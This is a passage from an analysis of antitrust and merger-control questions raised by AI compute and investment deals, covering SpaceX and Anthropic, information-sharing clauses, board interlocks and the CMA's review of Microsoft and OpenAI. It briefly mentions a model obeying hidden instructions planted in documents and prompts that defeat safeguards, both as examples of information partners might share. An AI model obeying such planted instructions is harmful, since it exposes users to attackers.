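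The EU and German tests would probably produce the same result, because Anthropic depends on SpaceX but SpaceX apparently has no shares or board rights in Anthropic. The UK test is more flexible, but the CMA's draft guidance is concerned with financial dependence on an investor, and here Anthropic is paying SpaceX.

### The claimed right to reclaim the compute

Musk's claim that SpaceX could take back the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity suggests a more direct form of influence. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes the posts in which he made this claim. Musk wrote that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff the week before to learn how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, and that he was impressed. He also wrote that SpaceX would supply compute to AI companies that took "the right steps" to do the same.

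Neither SpaceX's description of the agreements nor published accounts of Anthropic's filing mention such a right. These are summaries, so the full contracts could contain one, but no published contract text is known to include it. The SpaceX filing does give an ordinary commercial reason for taking capacity back, namely that SpaceX may want it for its own AI projects, which include Grok. Reclaiming the chips could therefore weaken a competitor and strengthen SpaceX's own model at the same time.

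If the harm clause exists, it could let SpaceX leave before early 2027, when the enlarged agreements first allow an ordinary exit. After that, the clause would still matter if it let SpaceX switch off the computers without 90 days' notice. Willison, a software developer, presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

Musk has since made softer promises. In May he said that SpaceX would give Anthropic a reasonable "off-ramp" but might need the compute back if supplies became very tight. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is ‘Clear AI Leader’* (2026) reports that in July he pledged never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly". Anthropic would struggle to enforce a post on X, particularly one with a term as open to interpretation as "badly". The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg in May that there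 was an 80% chance the deal would still exist in two years. Munster was less concerned about the wording of the provision than about the possibility that Musk would change his mind.

### Can a threat to withdraw compute steer a release?

A supplier can influence a developer without a contractual veto if the developer expects to lose capacity after making an unwelcome decision. How much it would lose depends largely on how long it needs to find replacement computers. Let *m* be the monthly profit the developer earns from the capacity, *r* the number of months it needs to replace it, and *n* the notice period in months. If *r* is longer than *n*, withdrawal costs the developer

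*D* = *m*(*r* − *n*).

If it can replace the capacity within the notice period, it loses nothing in this simple model. Now suppose that releasing a certain model would earn the developer *V*, and that it sees a probability *p* that the supplier will respond by withdrawing. The developer does better to hold the model back when

*pD* > *V*.

Suppose the capacity earns a developer $1 billion a month and takes nine months to replace, and the supplier must give three months' notice before withdrawing it. Withdrawal would leave the developer without the capacity for six months, at a cost of $6 billion. If the developer sees a 20% chance that a release would lead to withdrawal, its expected loss is $1.2 billion, enough to deter a release worth $1 billion. The expected loss would rise to $1.8 billion with no notice and fall to zero with a year's notice. A developer worried about such pressure may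 therefore gain more from a longer notice period than from a careful definition of harm.

The same calculation applies to decisions about safety and model behavior. A supplier could press the developer to test a model longer, or to remove a safeguard it dislikes. In February 2026, before the companies did business, Musk accused Claude of hating several groups of people and told Anthropic to "fix it". Anthropic could ignore that as criticism from a competitor, but it would find the same demand harder to ignore from a supplier of much of its compute. Nothing public indicates that Musk has tied the compute to any change in Claude.

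Withdrawing compute is nonetheless a poor way to control a particular release. Unlike a veto, which stops one model, ending the contract removes capacity from everything the developer runs on it. The developer can still launch the model during the notice period, though it may lack the computers to serve it after the contract ends. The supplier also loses its customer and can make no further threats. More plausibly, the developer becomes generally cautious and avoids annoying its supplier without ever receiving a demand. An authority would have trouble detecting this because the documents would contain no refusal or instruction.

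### Who depends on whom?

Anthropic has many suppliers besides SpaceX. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists commitments of $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon's cloud and $31 billion to Microsoft, among others. By November Anthropic's commitments of all kinds came to about $901 billion. SpaceX's ceiling of $120.5 billion equals about 13% of that, so SpaceX looks replaceable.

SpaceX's compute looks less replaceable over the next year. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of Anthropic's filings, estimates that Anthropic will pay about $46 billion under its longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027. Another $213.8 billion of commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or facilities, or can be terminated, and nearly all of that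 money is due after September 2027. If SpaceX gave notice in January, its first agreement with Anthropic could end by early April, before much of the replacement capacity was ready. However, Anthropic says that short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, so SpaceX's share of spending overstates its share of the computing.

That higher price gives Anthropic a reason to drop SpaceX before its other suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors expects it to do so, since Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud's AI business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. A supplier can't easily threaten a developer that is ready to leave, but a developer isn't ready until its replacement computers are running.

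SpaceX also depends on Anthropic. IBTimes UK reports that one unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that Bloomberg had identified this customer as Anthropic. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting computing power to those two companies, and that Musk has sidelined some internal AI projects.

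SpaceX's dependence on Anthropic as a customer restrains it less if it has another use for the computers. Cutting Anthropic off would lose SpaceX billions of dollars if the computers then stood idle, but very little if another customer took them the same week. A compute shortage makes it easier for SpaceX to replace Anthropic and harder for Anthropic to replace SpaceX, so this dependence protects Anthropic least when Anthropic most needs the capacity.

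### Ordinary refusal to deal

A supplier can also end a contract for reasons unrelated to a customer's models. SpaceX's contract with Google lets either company leave on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026 (Asianet Newsable, 2026), so the clause in Anthropic's agreements looks like a normal SpaceX term. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, or roughly $8,400 per chip, compared with about $3,800 under Anthropic's early terms. The chips may differ, but a gap that large could give SpaceX a commercial reason to renegotiate with Anthropic or find another customer.

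US antitrust law generally lets companies choose whom they supply, even when the customer is a competitor, with narrow exceptions for monopolists. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas, which had ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell it lift tickets even at the retail price. SpaceX would be hard to call a monopolist in compute, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out AI computers. If SpaceX simply gave notice and took its chips back, it would probably break no antitrust law.

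SpaceX would face more legal risk if it used the threat to obtain a promise. Suppose it told Anthropic that it would give notice unless Anthropic postponed a model that competed with Grok, and Anthropic agreed. The two rivals would then have agreed to limit competition, and section 1 of the Sherman Act could apply even if SpaceX owned no part of Anthropic and didn't control it. If Anthropic instead postponed the model on its own, only because it feared how SpaceX might react, there would probably be no agreement to challenge, although customers would wait just as long for the model.

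## What information may a partner receive?

A strategic investor may usually receive the information it needs to value its stake, host the developer's models or build them safely into its own products. If the investor also sells competing models, the developer should keep its launch dates, prices and research plans away from the people who run that business.

### How sharing information can break the law

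Exchanging information with a rival can create liability under section 1 of the Sherman Act in two ways. An exchange of price lists, for example, can be evidence that the rivals agreed to fix prices. Even without such an agreement, the exchange itself is illegal if it harms competition more than it helps. Courts call this weighing of effects the rule of reason. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court let an employee pursue such a claim against 14 oil companies that had shared salary data. The court considered how old and specific the data were and whether they were public.

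Suppose a cloud provider has 8 million subscribers paying $20 a month for its own AI assistant. It expects its partner to launch a better one in June and plans to cut its price to $15 beforehand. If it learns that the launch has slipped to September, it can postpone the cut for three months and collect an extra

8 million × $5 × 3 = $120 million.

The two companies have agreed nothing about prices, but customers pay more because one rival knew the other's schedule.

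An AI partnership often has a written contract that entitles the investor to the information. A plaintiff could use that contract to prove that an agreement existed, which is difficult in many antitrust cases. The dispute would then be about whether the investor's right to the information harmed competition and whether the partnership needed it.

US companies have little official guidance on what information a partner may receive. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, and *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, from the law firm Wiley, describes the resulting lack of guidance. The FTC has since asked the public whether information and data sharing needs new guidance. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports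 that the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia want close attention to information sharing and no exceptions for particular industries.

In recent rulings on pricing software, two federal appeals courts each asked whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). These rulings suggest, by analogy, that a cloud provider hosting several AI developers takes a greater risk if it combines their usage figures to set its own prices than if it keeps each developer's figures separate.

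### Omnicare v. UnitedHealth

Companies planning a merger have to exchange some sensitive information, because the buyer needs it to value the business. The leading US case on how much they may exchange arose from the health insurer UnitedHealth's 2005 negotiations to buy a smaller rival, PacifiCare. Both insurers were preparing plans for Medicare Part D, a new government drug benefit, and bargaining with Omnicare, a pharmacy company that served nursing homes.

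UnitedHealth agreed to pay Omnicare the list price of each drug less 12%, plus a fee. PacifiCare held out for 16% off, and Omnicare accepted two weeks before PacifiCare's merger with UnitedHealth closed. UnitedHealth then moved to PacifiCare's contract. If a drug had a list price of $100 and cost Omnicare $78, the switch cut Omnicare's margin from $10 to $6, before fees. Omnicare sued, alleging that the insurers had used their merger talks to plan this.

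The insurers won without a trial, and an appeals court upheld the ruling. Judge Tinder (2011), in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Unitedhealth Group, Inc*, agreed with the lower court that judges had to "walk a fine line". Allowing lawsuits over every business conversation during merger talks might deter lawful mergers, but excusing any exchange because a merger was possible could let rivals stage sham talks or behave as a cartel in the months between signing and closing.

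UnitedHealth's board needed the information to judge whether PacifiCare had priced its drug plans sensibly before deciding what the company was worth. The figures were forecasts, which are more sensitive than old results, and PacifiCare did reveal the 16% discount it expected to get from pharmacies. But most of the rest was averages, estimates and words such as "roughly" and "higher". *Seventh Circuit Affirms that Omnicare's "Gun Jumping" Claim Missed the Mark* (2011), by Robins Kaplan, the firm that had defended UnitedHealth, quotes the finding that this was "generalized and averaged high-level pricing data, policed by outside counsel".

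The insurers also limited who saw the information. An actuary from a UnitedHealth affiliate met PacifiCare's staff, wrote a report on the risks, and then did no further work on Part D. PacifiCare's outside lawyers removed sensitive details from the report and sent it to UnitedHealth's outside lawyers, who reviewed it again before passing it to a handful of executives. The person who oversaw UnitedHealth's pharmacy contracts for Part D did not receive it. Ropes & Gray's *District Court Provides Clarity Regarding Gun Jumping Issues* (2009) adds that the trial court gave weight to confidentiality agreements that created a "clean room" for the data.

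Some of the insurers' emails looked suspicious. Nine days after the merger agreement, a manager at PacifiCare's contracting arm predicted that Omnicare would soon be begging to come in, and a colleague replied "Let them beg!", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Omnicare Decision* (2009). The insurers still won, because the evidence was at least as consistent with two companies bargaining separately as with a conspiracy.

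Less careful companies have fared worse. Mondaq's *Seventh Circuit Outlines Merger Discussion and Due Diligence Safeguards* lists exchanges that the Justice Department has challenged, including exchanges of customers' contract terms and rates, letters about negotiations, and full drafts of proposed contracts. The buyers in the XCL and Altice cases also received detailed commercial data with few or no limits on its use.

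Omnicare's case is only a partial guide to AI partnerships. The appeals court decided that a jury could not infer a price-fixing agreement from this evidence, but it did not approve a list of things that rivals may share. UnitedHealth was also buying the whole company and needed to value it only once. An investor that holds a minority stake for ten years can justify seeing quarterly accounts, but would find it harder to justify receiving weekly revenue trends, as FTC staff found one investor did.

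### What AI partners exchange

No known decision classifies the information AI partners exchange, so the table applies the Omnicare factors by analogy to an investor that has its own competing models. A clean team is a small group of staff or outside advisers who do no competing work and pass on only what lawyers have cleared.

| Information | Competitively sensitive? | Form in which the partner could receive it |
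|---|---|---|
| Release dates | Yes, until announced | A date range, for the engineers preparing the launch |
| Unreleased models | Yes | Access for a clean team, if the partner will host the model |
| Capability test results | Yes, until published | Before release, whether the model can do the partner's tasks |
| Safety test results | Partly | Known faults, necessary safeguards, and pass or fail |
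| Training methods | Yes, often long after release | Published papers, and usually nothing more |
| Usage data | Yes, if recent or tied to named customers | Full data on the partner's own customers, and older totals for the rest |
| Compute forecasts | Yes, if tied to a model | Total capacity by quarter and region |

Safety results are hard to classify because many also measure capability. A test of whether a model can break into computer systems measures danger, but a rival can also infer from a high score that the model is good at programming. The partner usually needs to know only that the model passed with certain safeguards switched on. If it needs the scores themselves, for example to decide whether its own customers require extra protection, a clean team can read them.

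Details of an attack are easier to share. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* discusses a 2014 policy in which the US agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The policy covered technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, costs or strategic plans. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards closely resembles a threat signature. The policy may not settle whether companies can share information about capabilities or coordinate release timing.

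Compute forecasts can reveal more than the developer intends. Suppose a developer asks for 100,000 chips for 90 days to train one model, and each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The provider can estimate the size of the training run:

100,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

If the same forecast includes a jump in capacity for serving customers from mid-June, the provider can also estimate the launch date. Its data centre planners need to know how many chips to install and where, but not which chips are for training. Combining training and serving capacity in one quarterly total hides much of this, although a provider that runs the machines may still see the pattern once the work starts.

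Clean teams are harder to run in AI than in health insurance. Few engineers understand these models, and those best able to connect a partner's model may also be needed to work on the investor's own. An engineer who returns to that work will still know any training method learned from the partner. In Omnicare's case, it helped that only senior people received the report, but at an AI company the same people may decide when competing models launch.

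### Safe integration and wider plans

A partner that puts a developer's model into its own product needs to know what inputs the model accepts, how much computing power it uses, where it tends to fail, and which safeguards must stay on. The partner also needs warning before the developer withdraws a version that customers rely on.

One test for sharing information is whether the integration team would do its work differently if it knew. Suppose the developer finds that its model obeys hidden instructions in documents, and the partner has built the model into its office software. The partner needs the details immediately so that it can block the attack, but it does not need to know that the developer's next model will fix the weakness, cost 30% less and launch on 12 May. If the partner will host that next model, its engineers need an approximate launch date, but they can prepare the servers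 without knowing the price or what the developer plans to build afterwards.

### Directors and observers

A seat on the developer's board gives an investor access to much more information than an integration team needs, because boards discuss strategy, budgets and unreleased products. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 US antitrust law, forbids interlocking directorates, in which one person serves as a director or officer of two competing corporations. The government does not have to show that the person misused the position, and the usual remedy is for the person to leave one of the boards. In December 2024 the Justice Department required two directors of the video game company Epic Games to leave its board because they also sat on the board of Tencent, another video game company, according to Cadwalader's *Board Observers Are Subject to the Antitrust Laws' Prohibition on Interlocking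 Directorates*. National Law Review's *Private Equity's AI Bet* (2026) reports that US antitrust agencies have undone or prevented more than two dozen interlocks since 2022.

The ban has exceptions for small overlaps. One applies if either corporation's competing sales are less than 2% of its total sales, which favours very large investors. A company with $300 billion in annual sales could share a director with an AI developer while earning $5 billion a year from competing products, because 2% of its sales is $6 billion.

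Section 8 names directors and officers. It does not name observers, who see the same papers as directors but cannot vote. If section 8 is meant only to stop one person from directing two rivals, there is little reason to include observers. If it is also meant to stop rivals from learning each other's plans through a shared board member, an observer's lack of a vote makes little difference.

### The interlock claims in Musk v. OpenAI

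Elon Musk and xAI raised this question in a federal lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, citing two people. Reid Hoffman joined Microsoft's board in 2017 and was also a director of OpenAI from March 2018 to March 2023. Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive, held the company's observer seat at OpenAI from November 2023 until Microsoft gave it up in July 2024. Hoffman's was an ordinary case of one person on two boards, and the main dispute would have been whether the companies competed at the time. The claim about Templeton depended on treating an observer as a director.

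In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, giving their view of the law but taking no position on whether Musk should win (PYMNTS, *FTC, DOJ Weigh Antitrust Issues in Musk's OpenAI Case*). *Director Interlocks* (2025), on the DealLawyers.com blog, quotes their position that section 8 "bars relationships that create an interlock regardless of form", which would include observers. The agencies also wrote that a resignation was "not sufficient, on its own, to moot a claim", according to Gizmodo's *Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI Gets a Boost From Lina Khan's FTC*.

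The filing came in the last days of the Biden administration, but commissioners from both parties supported it. Ferguson (2025), joined by Holyoak, backed it in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* and objected only to an argument based on section 5 of the FTC Act, which separately bans unfair methods of competition. Ferguson now chairs the FTC, so companies have reason to take the agencies' view of observers seriously.

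The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (March 2025) did not reach that issue, because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the claim. Hoffman and Templeton had both left before the plaintiffs added the section 8 claim in November 2024, and nothing suggested that either would return. The agencies had discussed mootness, which arises when a dispute ends after someone has sued, but the judge reasoned that the plaintiffs had no live claim that a resignation could make moot.

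The judge dismissed the interlock claim and refused to bar the companies from benefiting from improperly shared information. The ruling makes a private lawsuit harder if the investor gives up its observer seat early enough, but it does not establish that such a seat is lawful or that Microsoft properly used what it learned.

The plaintiffs also alleged that OpenAI had told investors not to fund its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied this but said that certain investors with continuing access to confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in rivals. The judge found too little evidence for an injunction and accepted that such a limit might have a legitimate purpose, but did not decide whether it did.

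The court put the remaining antitrust claims on hold in April 2025 (Atkins, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*, 2025). Musk lost the first trial, on claims about OpenAI's charitable purpose, in May 2026 because he had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The antitrust claims then resumed. They concern OpenAI's alleged limits on its investors and Microsoft's exclusive licence and compute supply (Mondaq's account of the lawsuit, October 2026). In June the judge doubted that these claims could succeed, given the fierce competition in AI, but asked for fuller arguments. In July the judge appointed a mediator (MLex, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk and xAI have chosen not to amend their complaint again, so the observer question is unlikely to return in this case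 except on appeal.

### An information clause, before and after

Section 8 does not cover an investor's contractual information rights, but section 1 of the Sherman Act can. Suppose a cloud provider with its own models invests in a developer under this clause:

> The Developer shall promptly give the Investor any information the Investor reasonably requests about current and future models, including release plans, test results, training methods and capacity needs.

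Any employee of the investor could receive the information and use it for any purpose, including work on a competing model. "Reasonably" is little protection, since a rival's curiosity about a launch is perfectly reasonable from the rival's point of view. A better clause would start from the work the investor has to do:

Under a sample information-sharing clause, the developer must give the investor's integration team the specifications, known faults, required safeguards and relevant safety results of each model the investor may host or use. The developer must immediately report any vulnerability that endangers users of those models, and the investor may use the report only to protect users. The developer must also tell the integration team the two-week window for each launch on the investor's cloud, 45 days before the window opens. It must send quarterly accounts to the investor's finance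 staff and forecasts of total capacity, by quarter and region, to its data centre planners. The developer need not disclose training methods, other unreleased models, or its direct customers' prices and usage. Members of the integration team may not work on the design, pricing or launch of competing models during their service or for nine months afterwards. Except for vulnerability reports used to protect users, they may pass on only summaries that outside counsel has approved. The clause gives the investor no right to approve or delay a launch.

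The improved clause still gives the investor advance notice of launches because its engineers need time to get the servers ready. Forty-five days may be too short for a model that needs new hardware, so the companies could agree on a longer period for such models. Paragraph 2 omits legal review because a three-day review could leave users exposed to an attack in the meantime.

The nine-month restriction will probably be the hardest to negotiate. If the developer releases a model every three months, most of what a departing team member knows about launches will be out of date by the time the restriction ends, though knowledge of the model's design may last longer. The investor has to keep some of its scarce engineers off its own models for most of a year. It could instead use an outside contractor for the most sensitive work.

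Altman's condition, under which an investor loses access when it invests in a rival, would not work here because this investor already competes with the developer. The developer has to rely instead on the separation of the investor's staff, which it cannot easily check from outside. Requiring the investor to name the team's members and record everyone who opens a document would help. If the investor then cut its prices a week before the developer's launch, the record would show whether anyone who set those prices had opened a document containing the launch date.

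## How have regulators judged Microsoft's rights over OpenAI?

Authorities in the United Kingdom, the European Union and Germany have each examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and concluded that merger law did not cover it. Only the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its reasoning at length. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft could strongly influence OpenAI's commercial policy but could not determine it. The public version of its decision does not discuss the board the two companies had set up to review new models for safety.

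### What Microsoft got for its money

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and more in October 2024. Its rights changed over that period, as the CMA set out in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). At first only Microsoft could commercialise new technology from the partnership, but from 2021 OpenAI could commercialise some of it too. The 2023 contract, which was to last about eight years, gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with exceptions for OpenAI's own use and for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system as capable as people across most kinds of work. OpenAI had to run all its models and services on Azure and buy a series of supercomputers from Microsoft.

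Microsoft had few formal rights to govern OpenAI. Until 2023 it could appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements removed that right. Its voting rights in the for-profit company were limited to the usual protections for a financial investor.

The agreements capped Microsoft's return at a multiple of its investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. GeekWire reported from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board had projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion, about seven times the investment. Fortune (2023) described the arrangement as OpenAI "lending the company to Microsoft" until it had paid Microsoft back. That fairly describes who would get the profits, but a right to profits does not let its holder choose the products. Groza and Oudin, in *Big Tech-Small AI Partnerships*,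 put Microsoft's stake at 49%. OpenAI's for-profit arm was by then an LLC, so if 49% was also Microsoft's share of the profits, it was just below the 50% that counts as control under the HSR Act.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described other rights at the trial. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Microsoft could place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and in future it may have one for every ten OpenAI employees. Microsoft could also take part in "major decisions" that affected its commercialisation of the technology. This right was weaker than a veto, but it could have extended to the release of OpenAI's models, because Microsoft sold them.

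Microsoft's consent rights are harder to assess because the CMA blacked out what they covered, at the companies' request. It also blacked out the end of a sentence about something neither company could do with OpenAI's models. The missing words plausibly refer to publishing the weights, since OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it could now release some open-weight models.

One of Microsoft's reported rights did concern safety. OpenAI's charter contains a "merge and assist" commitment to stop competing with another developer that came closer to building AGI safely, and to help it instead. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made this the main safety demand in the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. According to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, Amodei discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any such merger. A veto over a company's sale is an ordinary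 protection for minority investors, but this one could have stopped OpenAI from keeping its most demanding safety promise. No authority is known to have considered this veto.

### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board was the part of the partnership closest to release decisions. It reviewed the most capable models before release, as well as models that either company was about to use in further products. Microsoft (2023) told the UK government that the two companies had established the board's procedures in 2021, before any law or public commitment required such reviews. Staff recorded in detail how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including through adversarial testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. Microsoft then separately reviewed the safety of its own products.

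Microsoft named no reviewed model other than GPT-4, and it did not identify the board's members or set out their powers.

Insiders' accounts suggest that the joint board could at least withhold approval. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. The board she meant may have been the joint board.

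The best-known dispute about the board concerned a release by Microsoft. In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that some colleagues believed the test used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The NZ Herald reports Kokotajlo's further claim that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. Microsoft denied the allegation, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

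Microsoft later changed its account. The company confirmed that it had used GPT-4 after the New Yorker investigation appeared, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The magazine had reported that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, another OpenAI director, reportedly heard about the test informally after a board meeting where Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft's confirmation settles which model it used, but the claim that it bypassed the safety board still depends on the insiders' accounts.

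If OpenAI needed the joint board's approval for a launch, and Microsoft's members could withhold it, Microsoft had a veto over a competitor's releases. But in India, Microsoft apparently ignored a check that OpenAI wanted to apply. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. An authority would need the board's voting rules and minutes to judge whether it gave Microsoft any control, and these are not public.

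It is unclear whether the joint board still exists, though neither company is known to have announced its closure. In a February 2025 account of its safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) described two bodies of its own, a Safety Advisory Group that assesses risks and makes recommendations to management, and a committee of OpenAI's directors, announced in May 2024, that oversees major releases.

### Why the CMA could not review the original influence

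The CMA opened its inquiry in December 2023. It believed Microsoft had acquired material influence, the lowest level of control in UK merger law, more than four years earlier. Microsoft eventually agreed that it had held such influence since 2019. By then it was too late for the CMA to review that acquisition of influence, because it must generally refer a completed merger for an in-depth investigation within four months of completion or of the main facts becoming known, whichever is later.

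In 2019, CMA staff thought Microsoft's deal with OpenAI did not merit an investigation because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. Microsoft sent them a briefing note about its new agreement in February 2023, and they again decided not to investigate, this time because Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and the new terms did not change that. The CMA could therefore review the partnership only if Microsoft had since moved from material influence to de facto control.

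A veto is weaker evidence of de facto control than of material influence. The CMA gave the power to veto proposed policies as an example of influence, and said that de facto control requires the ability to determine policy. EU law, however, can treat the power to block strategic decisions as control. If Microsoft obtained a veto over every OpenAI release, the veto would be strong evidence of material influence, but Microsoft already has that influence and the CMA can no longer review it. The veto might therefore escape UK merger review unless, together with Microsoft's other rights, it let Microsoft determine OpenAI's policy.

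### The events of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab, then offered jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow him. A large majority of the staff threatened to leave. By the evening of 21 November, OpenAI had agreed to reinstate Altman and replace most of the board. The CMA began its inquiry because Microsoft's part in these events might have shown that it now controlled OpenAI.

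After reading the companies' internal documents, the CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events. OpenAI's directors had not consulted Microsoft about dismissing Altman and had given it less than an hour's notice. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but it found that Altman, OpenAI's executives and the staff had also played important parts. Microsoft commented on the proposed new directors only indirectly, through Altman, and the CMA did not consider Microsoft's role decisive.

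Evidence from the 2026 trial casts some doubt on that last finding. California Insider reports that Nadella acknowledged messages vetoing some proposed directors and approving others. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the nonprofit, said the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones. Both accounts could be accurate if Nadella gave opinions that OpenAI was free to ignore. But if every candidate he opposed dropped out, Microsoft had more practical power over the board than its formal rights suggested.

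Musk's lawyers argued that the departing directors had understood AI safety, while Nadella's candidates were meant to protect Microsoft's money. Nadella replied, "I didn't think the challenge was safety", and said the priority was to keep OpenAI from falling apart. The nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive, so a say in choosing them could affect safety decisions more than a veto over one model would. But helping to choose directors during a five-day crisis does not necessarily give an investor the power to direct them afterwards.

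### New investors, compute and consent rights

The CMA examined three ways Microsoft might control OpenAI: through its investment, its supply of compute, and its rights over OpenAI's technology and sales. It found that Microsoft had considerable influence in all three.

As OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft had regular contact with the company's senior managers and used its position to shape commercial policy. But in October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors, including more than $1 billion from Thrive Capital, and obtained $4.4 billion in bank credit. This gave it other sources of money if it disagreed with Microsoft. The nonprofit's board had also grown from four members to ten, most of them independent, and Microsoft had given up its observer seat.

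The CMA classed one of Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's planned restructuring as a typical investor protection, but said that the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence. OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use this right to gain influence on other matters. An investor that can block a restructuring the developer badly needs can ask for something in return for its consent, perhaps even a say over releases.

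Exclusive control of compute gave Microsoft another way to put pressure on OpenAI. The CMA found that this exclusivity had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. Six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced looser terms that gave it first refusal on new capacity and let OpenAI build more elsewhere, mainly for research and training. The new terms allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a proposed project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX to spend an initial $100 billion on AI infrastructure.

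Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could still exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI through compute, but it gave the looser terms particular weight in finding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI overall.

The companies' early accounts of Microsoft's consent rights did not fully match the later evidence. OpenAI first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. It later described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. The CMA also found "numerous instances" of conduct involving the consent provisions, but it redacted the details.

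The examples that remain legible are mixed. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently used OpenAI's ordinary API to build its product instead. When Apple proposed adding ChatGPT features to its devices, Microsoft seems to have been content to let OpenAI make the deal. The CMA also said that consent rights over a developer's commercial activities can amount to material influence or control, or contribute to a finding of either. That general principle fits a veto over releases.

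The CMA did not find that Microsoft had de facto control, because OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests several times, including by seeking new investors and other sources of compute. Microsoft pointed out that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023 to compete for Microsoft's business customers. In May 2024, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would connect to Google Drive as well as Microsoft's OneDrive. These examples are good evidence that Microsoft did not decide everything, but weaker evidence that it could not decide the few questions it cared about most. Outsiders cannot check because some passages are blacked out.

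### Did the CMA consider releases or safety?

The CMA considered model releases only as evidence of OpenAI's independence. It found that OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue, and it cited Microsoft's submission that OpenAI had launched new models on its own. It published no analysis of whether Microsoft could delay a launch or attach conditions to it.

The published decision mentions safety work only in OpenAI's claim that it alone decided how to divide its resources among research and training, safety, and commercial products. It does not name the Deployment Safety Board. A redacted passage may mention the board, but outsiders cannot use the decision as a precedent for treating joint safety review as either harmless or a form of control.

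The CMA defined a company's policy broadly enough to cover many safety decisions. The definition includes strategic direction and behaviour in the market, so a safety test that decides whether a model goes on sale would affect policy, though a test that only changed how engineers wrote up their results probably would not.

### The European Commission, Germany and the United States

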